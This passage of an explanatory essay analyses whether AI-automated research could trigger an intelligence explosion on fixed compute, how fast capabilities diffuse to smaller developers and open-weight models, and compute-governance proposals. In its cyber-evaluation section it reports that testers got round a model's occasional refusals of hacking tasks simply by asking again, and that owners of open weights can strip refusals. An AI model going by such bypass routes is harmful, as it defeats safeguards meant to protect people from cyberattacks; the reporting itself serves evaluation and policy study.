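The first two changes become more valuable as models grow, and they account for 88% of the total when every doubling counts equally. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate that each year the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by 63% while training budgets grew 4.1-fold. At those rates, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute as another benefits about 11 times as much from the same published idea. Better methods might have given someone who trained only very small models a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a decade.

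The large estimates are less certain than the small ones because they extrapolate from experiments whose biggest transformer had 29 million parameters to leading models with hundreds of billions. A slight error in the trend would change the result greatly. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The total is still smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better training data or many small innovations might explain the gap.

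Eight GPUs were enough to invent the transformer, but if the trend is roughly right, developers with thousands of GPUs received most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, and might even make a small model worse. A researcher with four GPUs would probably abandon it. Making many attempts, which Moravec compared to holding lottery tickets, is therefore not enough if it takes a large machine to find out which ones worked.

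This gives a large company an advantage that universities can't offset by having more researchers. The company can read a university's papers and test the ideas on its own chips, but the university can't test the company's ideas at the same scale, even if it learns of them. As long as outside researchers keep publishing, the company benefits from their work without paying their salaries.

AI systems could weaken the remaining argument for a large human workforce, because a developer whose agents can do research could use its chips to run more experiments as well as larger ones. However, copies of one model may tend to produce the same ideas, so a million copies could produce far fewer different ideas than a million people. Testing each idea would also still require chips.

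## Whether AI research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

An AI system that does research still has to test its ideas, and at the large developers testing already takes most of the research compute. A company might be able to run a million AI researchers but get no extra chips for their experiments. If those researchers can still find much better algorithms, the company already has what it needs for an intelligence explosion. If they mostly wait for chips, the pace will depend on chip factories and power stations, and therefore on suppliers in many countries.

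In practice the number of chips would keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it has been growing about 3.3-fold a year worldwide. Economists hold the number fixed to find out what better software could achieve before more chips arrive.

### A million researchers and the same chips

Hanson wanted Moravec to supply a production function for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines one that economists often use for whole economies:

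Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

K is the compute available for research, L is the research labour (human or artificial), and Y is the speed at which AI software improves. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight α is the importance of compute relative to labour, and Forethought sets it at one half. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ) for any mix of inputs. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and research needs both.

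Suppose the company keeps K at 1 and adds researchers without limit. When ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so it shrinks towards zero. Only α remains inside the brackets, and the speed approaches α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With equal weights, this limit is 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>, so research can never go more than 32 times as fast as at the start when ρ is −0.2, 4 times when it is −0.5, or 2 times when it is −1.

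The table adds the speeds that the formula gives for large but finite increases in labour.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 1 million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other kinds of production range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI point to American manufacturing, where the elasticity is about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4 and the ceiling about 6. A ceiling that low would rule out a dramatic explosion on existing chips.

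The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its weight at that point. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute makes up the rest, its weight is two-thirds, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

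However, the ceiling rises in proportion to K, so a company that quadruples its research compute in a year quadruples the highest speed it can reach. If the ceiling turns out to be low, the company needs more chips of its own, but chips don't need to be widely available.

### Harder ideas against more researchers

Even without a ceiling, research will slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

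Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows even though the workforce grows. But if the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, starting with one researcher, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, the whole series would take eight months.

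Eth and Davidson summarise this in a number r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together still improve software thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which they think may be close to today's yearly gain from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

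The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated that r was about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the image recognition estimate to between 1 and 4 because AI systems also gain abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power was growing during the years the data cover.

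Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from a figure of 1.4, doubles it to allow for new abilities, and raises it to 4 for techniques applied after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have bigger machines on which to discover new methods. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 because ideas would become harder to find before full automation arrives. Several of these adjustments are much larger than the 0.2 by which the final figure exceeds 1.

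Forethought puts the true value between 0.4 and 3.6 and gives a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. That probability comes almost entirely from the range, because about 60% of the range lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration, on the logarithmic scale Forethought uses.

Forethought then simulated a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumed that software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a middle estimate of 8. In about 60% of the simulations, the company made more than three years of AI progress, measured at the recent rate, within one year. In about 20%, it made more than ten years of progress. Forethought accounted for scarce compute in the initial speed-up and in r, but it assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, so a fixed stock of chips sets no upper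 limit on the speed of research in the simulations.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines the ceiling and the difficulty of finding ideas in one equation. The quality of the algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A<sup>φ</sup>F<sup>λ</sup>. F is the output of a production function like the one above, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows in step with A.

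The condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity. The table shows whether each condition holds under Forethought's middle estimates, which are 0.75 for φ, 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for the weight of labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Result with Forethought's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ is above 1 | 0.75, no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (weight of labour × λ) is above 1 | 1.05, barely an explosion |
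| Above 1 | φ + λ is above 1 | 1.35, an explosion |

When the elasticity is below 1, F soon reaches its ceiling and extra researchers stop helping. Progress could then accelerate only if better algorithms made further improvements easier to find without extra research effort. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an intelligence explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

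### What four developers bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then checked how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Computing became much cheaper over the period, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, so they were probably using it in place of labour.

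But the leading models also grew enormously. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. In that case, companies appear to have spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't replace them with more researchers. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this kind instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding any number of researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

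The first estimate uses somewhat better data. But accounting for the size of the leading models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

Both estimates rely on the crude assumption that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much that year on experiments and other development work as on final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap between their ratios is very large. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company could run. That estimate therefore depends mainly on changes in staff numbers, which include people who do no research.

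A developer could get much better evidence by randomly assigning some teams more researchers and others more compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. As a cheaper method, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought thinks that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also describe adding more workers of the same kind, but AI researchers could become cleverer as well as more numerous. Eight human researchers surveyed thought that raising every colleague to the level of the best would speed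 up AI progress about sixfold.

A laboratory with many researchers and few chips can also change its methods. It can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also avoid the wasted experiments that Aschenbrenner describes, and stop each run once the result is clear. Or they could concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions for a finished model or software that lets it use tools. Forethought argues that only one of these routes has to work.

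Forethought's most direct objection to the ceiling is that K should measure experiments rather than chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so the formula gives twice the speed for any ρ, and there is no fixed ceiling.

Better algorithms can speed up research on a fixed stock of chips only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. If researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, better algorithms don't help, because developers use the savings to train more capable models and the tests grow too. Forethought replies that the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so fewer such tests were possible, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. But the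 number of human researchers rose throughout that decade, which may have made up for the shortage of tests.

The scale experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest another difficulty, which is that the most valuable past improvements delivered their full benefit only on very large machines. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which the benefit of better algorithms can never exceed the amount of training compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips would reach that limit and gain nothing more from better algorithms, however many ideas its researchers had. But researchers may have found methods that suit large machines because their machines kept getting larger. With a fixed stock, they might look for methods that suit the machines they have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence for this kind of bottleneck shaky. It also argues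 that some earlier analyses underestimated the pace of software progress, which would make an explosion more likely, but it takes no firm view on which effect is larger.

Researchers' guesses are consistent with the cautious end of Forethought's range. Forethought reports that five researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress with 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast. Their average answer was about fivefold, which Forethought converts to tenfold for software alone. In the equal-weights formula, 900 times the labour gives a tenfold speed-up when ρ is about −0.2, and the speed-up then cannot exceed about 32-fold however much labour is added. Five people's guesses about a situation nobody has seen are weak evidence, but they are at least about AI research rather than another industry.

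Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

Even if experiments were plentiful, an explosion that required training a new leading model at each step could move no faster than those training runs, which take months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency improvement to shorten training. If methods become 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer can train a model in a third of the time and still give it ten times as much effective compute. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

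Trammell argues that dividing up the research could also be a problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that research proceeds at the pace of whichever is scarcer, the workers and equipment or the means of coordinating them. Coordination has usually kept up, but past workforces did not grow a thousandfold in a few months, as an AI workforce might. Teams of AI agents that share a project are an early attempt to solve this problem.

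Training data could also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure, and cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data.

### If better software is not enough

If software progress stalls, AI could still speed up its own development by improving the supply of chips. Forethought describes three possible intelligence explosions, with AI automating an additional kind of work in each. The percentages are its rough estimates of the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the listed work, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

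| Type of explosion | Work that AI automates | Chance of acceleration | Possible growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| AI-technology | Also chip research and design | 75% | 10<sup>18</sup>-fold | Also the semiconductor industry, including firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
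| Full-stack | Also making chips and building the factories | 90% | 10<sup>23</sup>-fold, using energy available on Earth | A much wider range of industries, perhaps with a large role for China and the Gulf states |

The chances rise with each row of the table, partly because hardware research has been so productive. Each doubling of total research effort has doubled the computing a dollar buys about five times. Manufacturing adds a simpler kind of growth, since doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. But the delays also get longer with each row.

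The explosions could also come one after another. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and progress picks up again later as AI improves chips and builds factories. The company that led the burst would then need chipmakers, but it would have far better AI than they did. The chipmakers' power over the company would depend on how long it could keep that lead and whether their governments were willing to withhold chips.

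In all three cases, a few very large buyers could take the extra computing. A full-stack explosion would need an enormous number of chips and the cooperation of many firms, but the chips would not have to be cheap enough for a household or a university to buy.

### The pace in 2026

AI can speed up its own development before it does all the work, so Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this had already begun. They asked whether progress would accelerate even if human staff and compute stopped growing. The answer depends on how strongly better algorithms improve AI, how strongly better AI boosts research, and how strongly extra research improves algorithms.

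They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, those 0.065 points would raise it by about 1%. They assumed that 1% more research effort eventually leads to 1% better algorithms, because both had been growing about threefold a year. An increase of about 15% per point would therefore be just enough to sustain a steady rate of progress, and a larger increase would make progress accelerate.

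The actual gain appears to have been smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers little or no benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate was very likely too high. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

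The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that algorithms improve tenfold a year counting all stages of development. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, and Anthropic's 9% would then be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms are still improving only at the old rate despite this extra work, the threshold is higher than 15%.

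AI seems to be getting more useful to researchers. In tests that Anthropic reported, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, and OpenAI's systems fell short of the forecasts in Naam's comparison. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

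They also expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which could produce a short spurt instead of a lasting explosion. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. AI could then at most halve the compute that training needs. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, even perfect software can only double its performance.

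AI is likely to make the fastest gains where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics or making a program run faster. A company's algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while its models got better only gradually at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could still spread to other work if the improved systems discovered, say, a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

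## How fast a capability spreads beyond its first holders

When a company's AI speeds up its own research, the methods that let it train a better model also let other developers train a model as good as last year's for less money. A few large holders of computing might start an intelligence explosion, and the price of computing would then affect how soon others could repeat it.

### One gain, two effects

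*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this spread using compute efficiency, which relates the money a developer spends on training to the performance of the resulting model. The relation can be written p = A(H(i)), where H converts i dollars into a number of operations and A converts those operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve H, and better algorithms improve A.

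Any such improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance a given budget can buy, so every developer, including the richest, can train a better model (the performance effect).

Suppose one developer has $1 billion to spend on training and another has $10 million. The table shows the model each budget buys as efficiency repeatedly rises tenfold, with each model valued at what it would have cost to train at the start.

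| Tenfold gains so far | $10 million buys a model that once cost | $1 billion buys a model that once cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 2 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

After one gain, the smaller developer can train a model that previously cost ten times its budget, and the larger developer can train one that nobody could have afforded before. After two gains, the smaller developer can train what the larger one could train at the start, but the larger one still has a hundred times the buying power.

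In this model, large investors therefore always reach a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and then individuals. To keep the model simple, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of improvements at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds for real developers, which changes how fast capabilities spread.

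### When the leader stays ahead

A developer that can spend a hundred times more on computing than its rivals gains little if extra computing no longer improves the result. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer could barely improve on them. Even when extra computing does improve a program, the improvement may have no practical use, as when a device that obeys a fixed list of spoken commands learns to recognise rare words.

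In the example, suppose a task needs a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, and that a better model would do the task no better. The larger developer can build the necessary model after one gain and the smaller one after three. From then on they are equally good at that task, even if the larger developer remains far ahead at harder ones. Much office work may be like this, since a better model can't improve on an invoice that is already correct.

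In a contest, however, the holder of a slightly better model can take most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where a slightly faster firm takes the profit before its rivals can. Computer security is partly a contest too, although an attacker can get in through any one opening the defender fails to close.

Some abilities also appear quite suddenly as models improve, as three-digit addition did in language models. If an efficiency gain gives only the largest developer such an ability, that developer has a monopoly on it until further gains let others catch up. It can use that time to win customers and build its model into products they find hard to leave, which can let it keep its market after it has lost its technical lead.

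Unlike digit reading, AI research has no obvious performance ceiling. If it has none, the developer with the most compute keeps its advantage in the work that drives an intelligence explosion, even as older capabilities become cheap.

### From a large budget to a small one

The length of the delay follows from two numbers. Suppose the first developer to reach a capability spends B dollars on training, and the cost of matching it then falls by a factor of f every year. After t years the cost is B/f<sup>t</sup>. Someone with b dollars can afford it once that cost has fallen to b, which happens after

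t = log(B/b) / log(f)

The delay depends on the ratio of the budgets, not their absolute size, and it grows slowly with that ratio. A group with a budget 10,000 times smaller than the first holder's waits only twice as long as a group with a budget 100 times smaller.

Two examples from Pilz and colleagues suggest values for f. Training a program to recognise 93% of the images in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

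More recent rates suggest somewhat shorter delays. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Chips also deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year, so the cost of a given performance falls by a factor f of about 4.5 a year. Cunningham and colleagues list a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, which would make f about 15 with the same chips.

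| Yearly fall in training cost (f) | Delay from $1 billion to $10 million | Delay from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 3.8-fold | 3.5 years | 7.0 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 15-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

The same formula applies to the cost of running a model. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a customer willing to pay $1 for a task that first costs $1,000 would wait about three to four years.

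Followers can sometimes move much faster than these rates suggest. They know the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI scores it at 148 on its capabilities index, against 150 for GPT-5, and estimates that its training took about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5's. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and one pair of models doesn't establish a trend. The comparison also leaves out any compute that went into other companies' models whose answers Moonshot may have used.

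Even that cheaper model, Kimi K2.5, would cost roughly $7 million to $14 million to train at the chip rents and speeds used earlier, based on an estimated 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Failed experiments and salaries would add to that. A medium-sized company could afford this, but a hobbyist with $10,000 would still have to wait years.

Leaders also increase their budgets, which changes the ratio B/b. If the leader's training budget grows g-fold a year and the follower's stays constant, each year adds log(g)/log(f) years to the delay for the newest capability. Pilz and colleagues reported that large investors were doubling their spending on training every two years. At f = 5, that adds less than three months to the delay each year. If a leader's training budget grew fourfold a year, as Epoch AI reports for Anthropic's total compute spending, the delay would lengthen by about ten months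 a year. The follower would still get each capability eventually, but would fall further behind the newest ones.

Secrecy also lengthens the delay, because f depends on which methods the follower knows. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Secret methods spread mainly when researchers change jobs, somebody leaks them or another team has the same idea. If the best methods save the most on very large runs, a small developer's costs also fall more slowly than a large one's.

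### A gaming card months behind the frontier

According to the formula, a person with $2,500 would need 4.6 years to match a model that cost $100 million if f is 10, and 6.6 years if f is 5. Yet in August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond science exam in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

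The difference arises because LG paid to train the model and published its parameters, so the card's owner needs only enough computing to run it. Epoch AI's measurement covers models that people can download, whereas the formula describes what they could build themselves. The short delay therefore depends on companies with large budgets continuing to give models away. If they stopped, existing copies would keep working, but anyone who wanted a better model would have to pay to train it.

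The true lag may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the models may do worse at ordinary work than their scores suggest.

Being able to run a model is also different from being able to improve it. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can adapt it to a new task or remove its refusals, but one H100 chip would need about 500 years to repeat Kimi K2.5's training. If a future open-weight model could do the work of an AI researcher, someone with one H100 would have one artificial researcher, perhaps a slow one, and almost no chips for its experiments. OpenAI could run the same model on hundreds of thousands of chips, so of the two, only OpenAI would be in a position to start an intelligence explosion with it.

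A customer who pays OpenAI for access gets the newest capability on the day of release without needing a copy of the model, but OpenAI can still monitor what the customer does, refuse requests and close the account. A government that steals a model's parameters also gets the capability at once, but it isn't subject to these controls and probably has the chips to use the model widely.

### How far behind the open models are

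Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag behind closed models had averaged four months since January. These averages cover many kinds of tests, and the lag can be longer for a particular skill.

Hacking is the most closely studied skill. A July 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier.

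In the second kind of test, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The main attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks lack defenders who would notice an intruder. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

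The open models were cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well. Safeguards made little difference, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking as of October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Counting closed models as well as open ones, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

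| What trails the frontier | Date of the finding | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Best open-weight models, many tests | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, many tests | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Best open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
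| Best open-weight models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend. The lag in general capability grew by a month between Epoch AI's two measurements, while AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. AISI also cautions that open models had not yet matched the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

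A later joint test by the two governments' institutes reached a similar result for Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software. The test measured how far each model got towards turning 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages into working attacks.

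### What a few months are worth

An open model's lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the same score, so it doesn't measure how far the leading models have moved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from a different index, produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time had already reached 60.

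On Epoch AI's index, the average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that average pace, a four-month lag would equal about 5 points. The gap can be larger because the leaders improve in jumps, and a follower only four months behind may not yet have matched a large one.

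If progress sped up, a lag of the same number of months would mean a much larger gap in capability. Suppose AI researchers made the leading company's models improve ten times as fast, at 140 points a year. A four-month lag would then be 47 points, more than the 32 points between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5. Even in Forethought's more moderate case, where three years of progress happen in one, followers four months behind would lag by about a year of progress at the old pace.

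The lag might not stay at four months. Followers could use AI researchers too, and would start to accelerate once their models reached the level at which the leader's acceleration began. If they then progressed just as fast, they would remain four months behind, and the gap in ability would close again when the leader ran out of improvements. But followers with fewer chips would probably progress more slowly. If the leader's explosion lasted only a few months, it could also end before theirs began.

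Distillation might also stop helping followers. They can copy a model's answers only if they have access to them, and a company that kept its best system for internal research would give them nothing to copy. The published lags are measured from a model's release. If the developer had already used the system for three months by then, a follower four months behind the release would be seven months behind the developer.

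A faster fall in costs would shorten the delay for people training their own models. If f rose to 1,000, the wait before someone with $10,000 could train what first took $100 million would shrink to 16 months. Nearly everyone would gain access sooner, but the leader would still have 10,000 times as much to spend, and much better methods to spend it on.

### Many small machines as one large one

Cheap machines might matter more if their owners could combine them. Volunteer computing has grown far beyond the screen-saver project that Bostrom described in 1998. In spring 2020 Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on volunteers' home computers. That is about the nominal speed of a thousand H100s, although Folding@home's calculations were more precise than those in AI training.

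Slow home connections remain a serious obstacle to training a large model. If a model has 10 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, each machine has to send an update of about 20 gigabytes at every step. This takes 0.4 seconds on a data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second, but 2.2 hours on a home connection that uploads 20 million bits a second. If training takes 100,000 steps, the home machine would spend 25 years just sending updates.

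The machines can avoid most of this delay by exchanging updates less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In their tests, the method worked as well as constant communication and exchanged 500 times less data. In the example, exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the sending time from 25 years to about 19 days.

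In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. This showed that training over the internet can work, but the chips were in professional data centres, in groups of eight with fast links inside each group.

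Home computers are also limited by memory. This method requires every group to hold the whole model and several extra numbers for each parameter. Training a model with 10 billion parameters by standard methods takes about 160 gigabytes, five times what an RTX 5090 has. Splitting the model across several homes would reduce the memory each machine needs, but the machines would have to exchange data within every training step.

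Other parts of AI development suit scattered machines better. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model can attempt problems separately and send back only their answers. Small experiments are also independent. A large group of volunteers could therefore contribute usefully to AI research, while the biggest training runs stayed in data centres.

### When anyone can start a dangerous project

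Some people worry about cheap computing even if it plays no part in starting the first intelligence explosion, because it determines how many others could start one later. Bostrom makes the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if we drew a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to get. If glass, metal and an electric current had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, a few people would have done it, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all.

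Even small risks add up as more groups become able to start a dangerous AI project. Suppose each group has a one in a thousand chance of starting one in a given year, independently of the others. With five groups, the chance that at least one does is 0.5% a year. With 500 it is 39%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. On this argument, expensive computing protects by limiting the number of these groups, and this protection weakens as the price falls.

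The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, has proposed very low limits for this reason. Its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s rent for roughly $210,000 to $420,000 a year and would take almost six years to perform that many operations.

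Better algorithms would gradually weaken such a limit. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, training that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in about four years. MIRI's proposal would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. Limits on chips alone would not stop that research, since about half of the training innovations in Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s.

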